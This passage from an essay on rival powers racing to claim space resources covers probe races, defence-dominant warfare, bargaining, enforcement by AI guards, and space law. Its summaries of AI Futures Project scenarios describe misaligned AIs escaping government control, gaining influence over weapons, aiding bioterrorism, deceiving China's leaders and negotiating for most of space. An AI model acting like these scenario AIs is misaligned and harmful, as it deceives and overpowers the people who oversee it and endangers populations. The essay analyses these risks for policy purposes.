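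| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.975 | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.9975 | 0.25% |

Nobody knows the value of r, because it depends on machines that nobody has built. If a slightly faster probe always won, a side could take every star by spending a little more than its rivals, and r would be high. If all probes travelled at the same maximum speed and each side's chance of winning a star equalled its share of the probes sent, r would be about 1. If sending more than one probe per star made no difference, r would be near 0, which is close to what Greenblatt believes.

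The waste also depends on how many times the rivals compete. In Dai's game, the new galaxy is as large as everything they already own. If they could launch from one galaxy directly to all 20 billion within reach, they could burn their whole starting galaxy and lose only one part in 20 billion of the total. But suppose r is 1, probes can travel only a limited distance, and the rivals compete again each time the settled region doubles. If they treat every round separately, they burn half of each new prize, and their losses approach half of the total.

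Dai similarly asked whether direct settlement might be impractical beyond some distance, in which case colonies along the way would have new targets to fight over. He also asked whether settlers could turn a star's mass into energy quickly, perhaps with small black holes. If they had to rely on the star's normal light, they could not use up much of its mass during a race.

The evidence seems to favour Greenblatt on speed, but it does not settle whether rivals would waste a great deal by sending ever more ships. Ord takes that possibility seriously and thinks there are no strong arguments either way.

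A smaller loss of matter could still be a large loss of value. Sandberg cites his earlier argument that civilisations could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing with the same resources if they waited for the far future, because computers need less energy in a colder universe. A civilisation that feared losing its stars to a rival might use them now instead.

Dai added the complication that resources might be worth more when one owner holds them together. The waste heat a black hole can absorb, for example, grows with the square of its mass. If value grew in the same way, half of the resources would be worth only a quarter as much as the whole. A rival who could not arrange to pool them would then prefer a coin toss for everything to a guaranteed half, which would make a fight more tempting.

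### Could anyone take a settled galaxy?

All of this assumes that whoever reaches a star first can keep it. Several people who have studied war between distant civilisations expect it to be defence-dominant, meaning that holding something requires far fewer resources than capturing it.

In 2026 the 80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin described an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge imagines a war between two civilisations that each use all the energy of a galaxy. The galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart, like the Milky Way and its neighbour Andromeda. Both sides have invented everything useful that known physics allows.

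An attacker's most powerful weapon would be a laser. If the attacker could combine the output of enough stars, it could deliver about 10³⁵ watts to a target the size of a planet. Blowing Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam would do it in roughly a thousandth of a second. The target would get no warning, because no signal can travel faster than the beam.

But the attacker would see its target as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Astronomers can predict where a star will be after five million years, but they could not predict the position of a settlement that kept changing course at random. A careful defender would therefore take hydrogen out of its stars and use it to fuel fusion reactors in billions of moving settlements.

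An attacker could hit moving targets with projectiles that steer themselves. At 90% of the speed of light, even a small one would do enormous damage. But a defender that saw the launch would have more than 250,000 years to prepare. A small push from a laser would be enough to make the projectile miss, and would take far less energy than the attacker had used to launch it.

An invasion fleet would do worse still. It would have to slow down, which would make it visible for thousands of years, and then fight an enemy that had all its industry nearby. Wiblin concludes that a prepared civilisation would be extremely hard to dislodge, and that an attacker would use more resources than it could hope to gain. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would make more of them by staying at home. He makes an exception for an attacker that wants to destroy the other side for its own sake.

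Sandberg reaches a similar view with a different argument. A civilisation that can turn matter into energy can threaten to burn its own resources rather than let an invader have them. If it did so, the invader would have spent resources on a war and gained nothing.

This scorched-earth threat may not be credible, because defenders who were losing might prefer to surrender and keep a little. Nor would it deter an attacker who only wanted to deprive them of their resources. The threat is also weak unless defenders can destroy a star's worth of energy quickly. That ability would make claims safer, but it would also let racers waste stars quickly, so the race itself could be more destructive.

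Stone (2026), in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, also expects physics to favour defenders. He adds that the advantage is a ratio whose size matters and is hard to determine.

The ratio matters because it determines how much owners have to spend on protection. Suppose taking a star system requires k times the resources its owner has spent defending it. An attacker who wants only resources will leave it alone if the attack would use up more than the system is worth, so the owner has to spend at least 1/k of the system's value on defence. That is 0.1% if k is 1,000, but 10% if k is 10, even if no one ever fights.

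### Wars closer to home

Most of the defender's advantage in Millidge's scenario comes from distance, but rivals from Earth would start much closer together. The table shows how out of date a laser's aim would be at three distances, and how much warning a defender would have if it saw the launch of a projectile travelling at 90% of the speed of light.

| Distance | Age of the laser's aim on arrival | Warning of the projectile |
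|---|---|---|
| Earth to Mars at their closest | 6 minutes | 20 seconds |
| The Sun to the nearest star | 8.5 years | less than 6 months |
| The Milky Way to Andromeda | 5 million years | about 280,000 years |

A planet cannot dodge an attack, because its orbit is predictable for millions of years. Wiblin accepts that only mature civilisations that have spread out have the defender's advantage, and that humanity is most vulnerable while it remains on a few planets.

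Some writers therefore expect war in space to favour whoever attacks first. *Colder Wars*, an essay by the pseudonymous Gwern, predicts that mutual deterrence will fail there and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, makes a more limited argument about the space around Earth. He thinks better weapons, more mobile spacecraft and better tracking of orbiting objects all help attackers and make conflict more likely. He recommends that the US Space Force concentrate on defensive technology and tactics and share more information.

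One planet might strike another first because each would struggle to know what weapons the other had developed. If one surprise attack could destroy a whole planet and its ability to retaliate, waiting would be dangerous even for a government that wanted peace. This is an extreme form of the first-strike advantage that Fearon described.

Still, it is hard to see why such an attack would be almost certain. Messages take only minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, and people could visit, trade and inspect each other's weapons. Either planet could hide missiles in deep space for retaliation, much as countries now hide them in submarines. An attacker would also have to worry about how any settlements on moons and asteroids would respond.

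In Nautilus, the philosopher Émile Torres used ideas from evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that spreading through space could make human extinction more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies that this view is largely flawed, and that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

### Weapons with no defence

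All of these arguments assume that attackers have to aim at something, which vacuum decay would not require. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and if part of it changed to a more stable one, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could outrun it or see it coming in time.

*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that space is unstable in this way at about 90%, and the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger the change at about 25%. One method would take less than a kilojoule of energy, roughly what a kettle uses in half a second. But it would also require a very large number of Higgs bosons, which are short-lived particles, in a precisely arranged state that nobody knows how to produce. Nobody using only the resources of the solar system seems likely to manage it. These numbers are one writer's guesses, and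 much of the uncertainty comes from physics that nobody can yet test.

Even a small chance of disaster could matter if enough people could cause one. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) argues that among many independent civilisations, one would almost inevitably cause such a disaster. If 100 billion settled star systems each had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of triggering vacuum decay, it would probably happen within about 700 years. In his later essay, Stone puts the probability that such dangers are real at 20% to 70%, "depending on the day". He also suggests that the danger would be much smaller if advanced civilisations came to share values.

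Nobody could gain territory with vacuum decay, so it would appeal only to someone who preferred destruction to losing, or who wanted to use it as a threat in negotiations. Other discoveries might help a conqueror. Faster-than-light travel, which Millidge's analysis excludes, would remove the delays that protect a distant defender. The analysis also assumes that the weapons people can imagine today are the ones that would matter millions of years from now, though a general in 1900 would have had no reason to think of nuclear bombs.

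### What secure claims do to the race

Defence probably has the advantage between galaxies and perhaps a smaller one between stars, but it may have none within the solar system. If defence does have the advantage between galaxies, there would be few wars over distant galaxies once people had settled them. Wiblin expects a stable patchwork in which each galaxy belongs to whoever colonised it first. He thinks a relatively brief period of settlement, lasting a few million years, would almost entirely decide who owned what.

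This strengthens the reason to arrive first, because a rival that lost the race could not hope to recover later.

Even so, if settlers need about 40 years to put a star system to use, a rival who arrived within that time might be able to push them out. In the earlier example, the side with 1% more resources gets 40 years ahead only after about 10,000 light-years. Beyond that distance, it could have its defences ready before its rival arrived. At shorter distances, the rival's probes would arrive while the system was still worth fighting over.

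A state or developer that feared a rival would soon be impossible to dislodge could also start a preventive war over industry in the solar system. Secure claims could therefore prevent wars in the distant future but give rivals a reason to fight before anyone had left for the stars.

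## Could rivals agree to share the universe?

Two rivals who split the reachable universe equally would get about ten billion galaxies each. If they agreed to this before either could build industry in space, they would have much less reason to race to claim resources there, or to attack each other to avoid losing that race. Whether they would agree depends on what they want resources for and what they stand to lose by racing. It is harder to tell whether the agreement would last.

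### A certain share or a chance of everything

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree in advance that whoever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that both countries would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything.

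This is clearly true of a government with satiable values. Suppose its satisfaction with a share x of the cosmic endowment is

x ÷ (x + 0.001)

A government with diminishing returns to resources might get half of its maximum satisfaction from a thousandth of them, with further gains mattering less and less. For a government with resource-linear values, satisfaction equals the share of resources it controls.

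| | Satiable values | Resource-linear values |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed 20% | 0.995 | 0.2 |
| A 20% chance of everything | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Smallest guaranteed share worth taking instead of the gamble | 0.025% | 20% |

The satiable government would trade the gamble for a guaranteed five million galaxies out of 20 billion. The linear government is indifferent between the guaranteed 20% and the gamble only if racing costs nothing.

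Suppose instead that a race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing, and that it wastes 5% of the resources even if they avoid catastrophe. On average, 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the resources are left for the winner. A side with a 20% chance of winning can then expect 17.1% of the resources, and its rival can expect 68.4%. If they agree to an 80–20 split instead, each gets about 17% more than it could expect from racing. These numbers are invented, but any risk of catastrophe or any waste would also make the split better for both sides.

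Overconfidence could still prevent a deal, just as it could before a war. If each side believes it has a 60% chance of winning, each will demand at least 51.3% of the resources, and these demands cannot both be met. Satiable governments would not have this problem, because each would settle for a small share.

A deal is especially attractive when the two sides want different things. Suppose a satiable government and a linear one have equal chances of winning the race. Without a deal, their expected satisfaction is about 0.45 and 0.43, respectively. If they agree that the satiable government gets 1% of the universe and the linear one gets 99%, these figures roughly double, to 0.91 and 0.99.

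The best time to make a bargain is before anyone knows who will win. Two equally matched linear rivals would each accept any share above 43%. If one of them later had a 99% chance of winning, it would demand at least 85%. Once it had won, it would gain nothing from a deal, because a deal could no longer prevent the losses from the race.

### Deals in three scenarios

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, has written several scenarios in which rivals divide space. They help illustrate how a bargain might work, but they are not evidence that anyone would make one.

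AI 2027 has an ending in which the United States slows down and builds a superintelligence that obeys a committee of company leaders and officials. China's AI is also superintelligent by then, but it is misaligned. It is less capable than the American AI and has less computing power, so the United States can offer it some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. The deal is therefore with an AI that has escaped Chinese control, and China's government gets nothing from it. AI 2027 warns that this ending is not a recommendation.

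AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) tells a longer story about such a deal. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, gain influence over the weapons of several countries and help terrorist groups make viruses. They estimate they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and expect to lose even that once the American AI, Elara-3, becomes much more capable. They therefore offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of space. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 keeps 25% for the United States and its allies.

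This is a very good result for the weaker side. If the two AIs valued resources linearly, they should have accepted anything over about 10%. They got 75% because Elara-3 wanted to avoid the deaths a war would cause, and because it preferred a smaller share to any risk of losing everything. The White House knows about the bargain. China's leaders think they are signing an arms control treaty, and the AIs later allow their government to fall.

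Kokotajlo commented that the scenario felt a bit too fast and too optimistic, though similar events often happen in the war games his group runs. The scenario's main writer thought it just as plausible that the deal would collapse into a world war. He chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to model.

The group's latest scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), recommends a plan for governments. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, a decade later than it would otherwise have arrived. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan uses the term "verified slowdown" for this delay. *AI 2040* has six named authors, including Kokotajlo and Greenblatt.

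The plan discusses space only in an epilogue and a supplement. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that this was because the team worried policymakers in Washington would find it strange to read about which type of auction should divide up the galaxies.

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critical essay, says the epilogue and supplement propose giving people all over the world claims to resources in space, which they could sell. One plan sets aside 10% of resources for people who have behaved altruistically. Another possibility is to distribute 10% of resources at first, 10% more after a century and 10% more after a millennium.

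### Would the winner keep its word?

The winner might break its promise, which is the same commitment problem that could lead to a preventive war.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI might help to solve it. Two countries with automated armies could build the terms of a treaty into those armies and let each other check that they had done so. They could also hand enforcement to "treaty bots", AI systems that belong to neither side. Agent-4, Deep-2 and Elara-3 do something similar when they design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce their division of space. AI Futures Project compares this to people accepting a government so that their neighbours cannot steal from them.

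A jointly built AI can solve the problem only if both sides can tell what it will do. Even the AIs that design Consensus-1 are not entirely confident that it has the goals they intended, and China's leaders wrongly trust it. This suggests that rivals should build such a system while their abilities are similar, because a country whose AI is much weaker than its rival's could not check its rival's work.

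They would also need time, because Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and factories take nearly a year to make enough chips that can run nothing else. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. They then fit large data centres with devices that let inspectors confirm nobody is training AI there, and gradually bring them back online.

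*AI 2040* would use ordinary inspections for much longer. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would move nearly all AI chips to data centres that both could inspect. *AI 2040* estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a country cheating with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would give the two countries roughly that long to develop AI that both could trust.

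Alexander also notes that arms control agreements tend to break down. The New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons partly collapsed in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

Unequal growth could undermine the agreement even if nobody cheated on chips. If America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would grow about ninefold in a decade. A country that gained that much might no longer need to keep its promises. The plan would therefore restrict AI-driven growth to special zones that both countries monitored. Governments that already distrusted each other would have to accept this unusually intrusive agreement before the danger was obvious.

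Enforcement would become even harder once settlers left the solar system. If defence has the advantage between galaxies, nobody could evict a settler who had taken more than the agreed share. News of the violation might take millions of years to reach the other parties, and each would prefer to leave the fighting to somebody else.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops an idea from the *AI 2040* supplement to deal with this. Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligent guard that would remain more powerful than anything the settlers built. The guard would stop them from seizing others' territory, and would let new probes leave only if they carried copies of the guard and obeyed rules against wasteful racing. People could then inspect the guard before launch instead of relying on a promise about the distant future.

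The guard could also enforce trades. In Forethought's example, Earl, who lives on Earth, agrees to spend some of his resources on what Andy values. In return, Andy, who lives in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run simulated copies of Earl. Without a guard, Earl might keep his side of the deal for two million years before learning that Andy had cheated.

### Would old claims survive superintelligence?

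Some critics think that planning how to share the universe is pointless because no human claim to property will survive the arrival of superintelligence. Property rights depend on somebody with enough power to enforce them. The Aztecs owned their gold, but this did not stop a Spanish army from taking it. A superintelligence that could use the galaxies for its own purposes would have no obvious reason to hand them to the people with a legal claim to them.

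Having many superintelligences might not help humans. The superintelligences might respect one another's territory because fighting would be too damaging, but humans would be too weak to take part in that arrangement. Even a superintelligence that respected contracts might persuade people to sign away everything they own.

This is a strong objection to buying shares in an AI company today in the hope of owning a galaxy, but a weaker one to a deal between rivals. If misaligned AI took everything, a government that had raced would end up with no more than one that had agreed to share. Governments deciding between racing and sharing should therefore compare the outcomes in which AI does what people want. In those outcomes, an agreement could survive if the AI had to obey it.

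The objection does show that signing a treaty would not be enough, because a small group that controlled an obedient superintelligence could ignore the treaty as easily as it could ignore its shareholders. Rivals would have to build the agreed division of resources into their AI systems, or into a system they shared, before either side became powerful enough to refuse.

### Who gains from threats?

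Even a division that everyone kept to might be unfair, because some rivals are more willing than others to risk a disaster. Wei Dai shows this with a game in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*.

Two players compete, and at most one can win. Both value their own victory at 3 and a disaster at 0. The altruistic player values its rival's victory at 2, while the selfish player values its rival's at 0. The altruist moves first and can surrender, pass or gamble. Gambling gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of causing a disaster. If it passes, the selfish player gets the same three choices. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

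The selfish player would never pass, because gambling is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it and passing is worth only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The altruist can foresee this when it compares its own choices:

| Altruist's choice | What follows | Value to the altruist |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 60% chance of winning | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Pass | The selfish player gambles | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Surrender | The selfish player wins | 2 |

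The altruist therefore surrenders, and the selfish player wins everything without taking any risk.

Greenblatt had argued that rivals would find it particularly easy to negotiate over space, because few of them were likely to want to expand no matter what they had to sacrifice. Dai replied that negotiation is easy in this game too, and that the more cautious player still loses even though nobody gambles and nothing is wasted.

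The altruist would do better if it could bind itself never to surrender. The selfish player could then get only 1.8 by gambling, so it would accept a lottery that gave it slightly more than a 60% chance of winning. At 60–40 odds, the altruist would get 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 instead of 2. Binding commitments help the cautious side here, but they would help the other side too, because a treaty bot that could make promises believable could also make threats believable.

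Stone doubts that a superpower could get a share of the galaxy by threatening nuclear war. He imagines two countries, only one of which can send ships to other star systems. If the other demanded half of the galaxy and threatened to bring about its own destruction otherwise, he thinks no one would believe it. He also thinks its leaders would not want to make the threat, since nuclear war would hardly serve their people's interests.

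If Stone is right, people have less reason to fear blackmail, but the weaker country also has no way to insist on a fair share, so it would have to make its bargain before it fell behind.

An AI's threats would be easier to believe if it did not mind being destroyed. In the AI Futures Project's story, Elara-3 advises the White House that the US could normally dismiss Russian and Chinese threats of nuclear war, but it recommends a deal because the AIs influencing those countries lack a human leader's fear of retaliation.

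One way to discourage threats is to give in often, but not always. Suppose a fair division gives each side half, and one side threatens to ruin both unless it gets 80%. If the other side gives in 60% of the time, the threatening side gets an average of only 0.6 × 80% = 48%, less than the half it could have had by dealing fairly.

This policy would be terrifying to carry out, because a rival that made the threat anyway would cause a disaster 40% of the time. But if the rival sees its own ruin as a loss ten times as large as the whole prize, a 3% chance of refusal would deter it. The policy should therefore work better against human leaders, who have a lot to lose, than against an AI that cares only about the prize.

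The *AI 2040* supplement warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide how the universe is divided, they will spend the critical years competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that letting people buy galaxies with wealth they already own would have a similar effect, because everyone would try to get as rich as possible before AGI arrived.

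### An autocrat's share

A deal that worked perfectly could still have a terrible result if one of the parties was a dictatorship. If the dictatorship received a fifth of the roughly 10²² reachable stars, its share could hold 2 × 10³¹ people at a time, using Bostrom's figure of ten billion people per star. A binding deal might keep them under that regime for billions of years and forbid anyone else to intervene.

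AI could make such a regime much harder to overthrow. Dictators have always needed supporters who could desert them, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that one with a loyal automated army and bureaucracy would depend on far fewer people. It adds that AI could store a regime's values and copy them unchanged, much as people have preserved scriptures and constitutions for centuries.

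Refusing to share could turn out worse than sharing, because the dictator might win the race. In the earlier example, a dictatorship with a 20% chance of winning has an 18% chance of ruling everyone, after accounting for the risk of catastrophe. Racing would give it 17.1% of the universe on average, while a deal would give it 20%. Someone who wanted as few people as possible to live under the dictatorship might narrowly prefer to race, if they ignored the catastrophe, but someone who mainly wanted free societies to survive would prefer the deal.

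Democracies could try to avoid this choice by developing AGI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours a project run by a coalition of democratic countries, partly because they seem more likely than authoritarian governments to encourage moral reflection, compromise and trade. But a powerful country outside the coalition would have more reason to fear being dominated, and so more reason to attack. Guaranteeing outsiders a share would reduce that danger, but it would bring back the original worry about what they might do with their share.

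An agreement could also require minimum standards in every share. *AI 2040* proposes rules against slavery and torture. In an Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant suggested adding a right to leave. Another objected that such rules would be nowhere near enough, because giving large regions of the universe to religious or political fanatics would still waste most of those regions' potential.

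One participant replied that people used to fight wars over which religion should prevail, and that agreeing to tolerate each other worked better than most of the alternatives. The participant also doubted that settlers would keep exactly the same beliefs for more than a few thousand years. A critic in the discussion pointed out that this is less reassuring if believers can tell an AI to keep them faithful. Even if only a few people did this at first, others might copy them to prove their loyalty.

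The guards that Forethought proposes could enforce minimum standards as well as borders. They would prevent settlers from causing suffering on an enormous scale or trying to destroy the universe, but would otherwise leave them free to govern themselves. If defence has the advantage over attack, the standards would have to be in place before the settlers left, since neighbours could not impose them later.

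Forethought acknowledges serious drawbacks. A flaw shared by every guard would endanger every settlement, but giving each guard a different design would make it more likely that at least one fails. The guards might have to monitor all large factories and computers. People might also choose bad rules and be unable to change them. Forethought would let legitimate authorities update the rules, perhaps after a vote, but making the rules easier to change would also make them easier to corrupt.

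The essay says its authors would probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee that the guards would enforce only a narrow set of rules. Nobody can guarantee that today. A dictator would also have to agree to limits on his own power, and he might more readily accept a rule against torture than one that let his subjects leave.

### How to divide it

The obvious ways to divide the universe would give the leading countries very different amounts. The figures for output below follow from Davidson's estimates.

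| Rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all 193 members of the United Nations | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Shares in proportion to economic output | about 25% | about 20% |
| Shares in proportion to population | about 4% | about 17% |

Even 0.5% is about 100 million galaxies. A satiable government should be happy with any of these rules if the alternative is a dangerous race. A 4% share would give the United States 98% of the most it could want, by the formula used earlier. But an American government with linear values and an even chance of winning would reject 4% because it could expect ten times as much from racing, so a fair rule might not stop those most inclined to race.

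Each rule would also encourage people to manipulate it. If every country got an equal share, a country could split in two to collect a second one. A rule that rewarded output would start another race for growth, and one that rewarded population would favour anyone who could copy themselves. Negotiators could prevent this by using figures from a past date, but then people born later would have no claim of their own.

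Dividing the universe equally among individuals would give everyone alive today about 2.4 galaxies. Each country's citizens would together own as much as their country would receive under the population rule, but the claims would belong to them rather than to their government. This would weaken an autocrat only if he could not force his subjects to hand over their claims, so someone outside his control would have to protect those claims.

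If people could sell their claims, ownership might soon become very unequal. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* compares such claims to the vouchers that Russia gave its citizens when it privatised state companies. Most people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy. The essay proposes banning the sale of shares of space, or distributing the more distant regions later.

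It also argues that inequality would matter more in space than on Earth. A second mansion adds little to a rich person's life, but if energy can keep a mind running, someone with a thousand galaxies might live a thousand times longer than someone with one.

A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* doubted that many people would sell, because there might not be enough money on Earth to pay them. But if buyers spent the equivalent of the world's stock of physical capital, which Davidson estimates at $400 trillion, they could offer each person about $49,000 for 2.4 galaxies. Many of the world's poorest people would find that hard to refuse, though most people in rich countries could afford to refuse it. Buyers could offer much more after an industrial explosion.

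Rivals could also postpone the decision. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about how to govern space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. By Ord's figures, a thousand years of reflection would put only about one in five million of the reachable galaxies out of range. People might use the time to learn what they would want if they were wiser, or to discover that a rule they had thought fair was a mistake.

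But the balance of power could still change during the delay, and a country that became dominant could settle the question by itself. Countries would therefore need to agree now on who would decide later. They would also have to prevent, possibly for centuries, anyone from launching probes early.

Rivals could protect themselves by guaranteeing each side a modest share now and leaving the rest undecided. With 1% each, two satiable governments would each have about 91% of the satisfaction they could ever get, and later generations could divide the other 98% of the universe. Rivals with linear values would find the guarantee much less reassuring, and might spend the whole time before the final decision trying to control it.

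## What does space law allow, and could it restrain a race?

Governments that wanted to agree on how to use space could build on the Outer Space Treaty, which has been in force since October 1967. The encyclopedia article *Outer Space Treaty* counts 118 member countries, including the United States, Russia and China. In *How to Make the Future Better*, written for Forethought, MacAskill points out that the treaty repeatedly refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as if everything else were an afterthought. The rest of the solar system holds vastly more resources than the Moon.

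### What the treaty forbids and leaves open

These are the articles that matter most for a race, in the text published by the United Nations (2002):

- **Article I** lets every country explore and use space freely, with access to all areas of celestial bodies. They must do so for the benefit of all countries.
- **Article II** forbids countries to appropriate any part of space, whether by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation", or in any other way.
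- **Article VI** makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. They must authorise and continually supervise it.
- **Article IX** requires countries to act with "due regard" for each other's interests, and to consult the others before doing anything that might cause harmful interference.

The treaty also bans nuclear weapons from orbit and military bases from celestial bodies. It does not ban conventional weapons aboard spacecraft, so it would not stop a country from arming a fleet of solar collectors with them.

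The Outer Space Treaty does not define "due regard" or set a standard for how closely a government must supervise its companies. A country that expects its activities to interfere with those of others must consult them but does not need their consent. The treaty sets up no court of its own to settle disputes, and any member can leave with a year's notice.

### Who owns what a miner digs up

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars countries from owning an asteroid, but it does not settle whether a company can own metal mined from one. Some governments tried to settle this in the Moon Agreement of 1979, which makes the resources of the Moon and the rest of the solar system the common heritage of mankind. But as 80,000 Hours notes, the biggest space powers never joined.

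The United States took the opposite approach in 2015, with a law that lets American citizens and companies own, use and sell whatever they extract in space. Its defenders can point to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the ocean but a crew owns its catch. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have also passed space mining laws. The Emirati law covers any company with a subsidiary in the country, so a mining company that disliked the rules at home could open one there.

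Since 2020 the United States has also promoted the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that more than 50 countries have signed. Signatories accept that mining can comply with the Outer Space Treaty. They also accept "safety zones" around sites, where other operators should take care not to interfere.

Georgia Tech's *The United States Should Act Now to Mitigate Conflict Escalation* (2025) describes an exercise in which American experts acted out a dispute over such a zone. In the scenario, an Indian company landed near the Moon's south pole in 2029 and declared a 50-kilometre safety zone, where an American and a Chinese company had already announced plans to land. The Indian team defended the zone as a technical precaution. The American team found it useful but worried that a large zone would amount to a claim of territory, and the Chinese and Russian teams rejected it. Because Americans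 played every part, the exercise is weak evidence of what Beijing would do, but real Chinese and Russian critics have raised similar objections. The organisers concluded that whoever acts first will set the rules unless there are shared procedures.

China does not oppose mining as such. SpaceNews reports that China plans to test the use of lunar resources on a mission around 2028, before building a research station in the 2030s. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the Chinese Delegation wrote that any use of space resources must comply with the ban on appropriation, and asked for principles to put the ban into practice. Mexico also insisted on non-appropriation, and on shared benefit, at the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 64th session* in May 2025.

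A UN working group is trying to find principles for space resource activities that governments can agree on. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, by its chair and vice-chair (Freeland and Ahmed, July 2025), separated the points on which governments broadly agreed from those on which they did not. The second group included the main point in dispute, a sentence stating that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that governments still had not agreed on that sentence in October.

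In April 2026, at the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, Freeland promised a consolidated draft by early September and up to six further meetings from 24 September, aiming for consensus by 2027. According to UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the UN General Assembly might then adopt the principles as a resolution, which would not be legally binding. The group's main work plan runs for five years. In that time, a Dyson swarm that doubled every eight months, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's model, would grow about 180-fold.

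### A company that turns asteroids into solar collectors

Suppose an American company sends robots to mine asteroids, makes solar collectors from the metal and puts them in orbit around the Sun.

| Step | What is lawful | What is disputed or unclear | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch the robots | The company may launch with American authorisation | How closely America must supervise it | Countries whose spacecraft are at risk |
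| Mine an asteroid | American law lets the company own the metal | Whether mining is a form of appropriation | China, Mexico and others that stress Article II |
| Keep rivals away | The company may ask others not to interfere | Whether a safety zone is a claim to territory | China, Russia and rival miners |
| Build collectors | No rule forbids it | Who is responsible for machines made in space | Countries that regard the metal as common property |
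| Surround the Sun | Every country may use sunlight | When use becomes appropriation | Anyone left without enough light or room |

The comparison with fishing fits mining on the Moon fairly well, because the Moon remains after the miners leave, but it fits badly if a company uses up a whole asteroid. *Resource extraction in outer space* discusses a 2023 NASA contract with the company TransAstra for an inflatable device to "envelop a noncooperative object". A miner that enclosed a small asteroid in such a device would control all of it before extracting anything.

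The UN draft includes a possible rule against destroying a celestial body, but governments have not agreed on it. A less disputed passage would require miners to restore a site to its original condition as far as practicable, which is impossible if the site no longer exists. Safety zones also pose a problem, because one that extended 50 kilometres from a mine would cover the whole of most asteroids.

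The law has another gap concerning the collectors themselves. Article VIII protects the ownership of objects that people launch into space or build on a celestial body, and Article VII makes countries liable for damage by objects they launch. But robots would build these collectors in open space, from metal that was never on Earth. If the collectors shaded Earth or hit another country's spacecraft, America could argue that it had not launched them. The UN draft lists the registration of such objects only as a possible topic for later.

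Other countries would also struggle to inspect the swarm. Article XII lets a country visit another's equipment on celestial bodies if it allows visits in return, but does not mention equipment orbiting the Sun.

Sunlight could be the most important resource, because it would make the company powerful. Text proposed for the UN draft would exclude solar energy from the definition of space resources. China also wants the group to concentrate on physical resources such as ice and rock, according to New Space Economy's *China Advocates for Cooperation and Compliance in Space Resource Activities*. Negotiators could therefore write detailed rules for metal that don't cover solar energy.

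Article II might still apply, since a swarm that captured most of the Sun's light would come close to appropriating it by use. But a few thousand collectors would look much like today's satellites, and the treaty sets no threshold for when a swarm becomes too large. Mei, a legal scholar at Shenzhen University, suggests judging private mining by a standard of non-exclusive use. If governments applied that standard to sunlight, they could ask whether the company had left others enough room to build their own collectors.

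### Rules written with advanced AI in mind

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that governments should restrict the seizure of space resources before anyone can seize them. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted almost 60 years nearly unchanged, so rules written for the first asteroid mines might still apply when much larger projects begin. They also argue that other countries would be more likely to stop a grab, while they still could, if it clearly broke international law. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* proposes persuading governments to read the Outer Space Treaty as a ban on "seizers keepers", though it adds that the present system may break down once the resources become valuable.

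MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments could ban large claims or require UN approval for them. These restrictions could also take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments would give up little under this arrangement if AI progress stalls, which should make it easier for them to accept.

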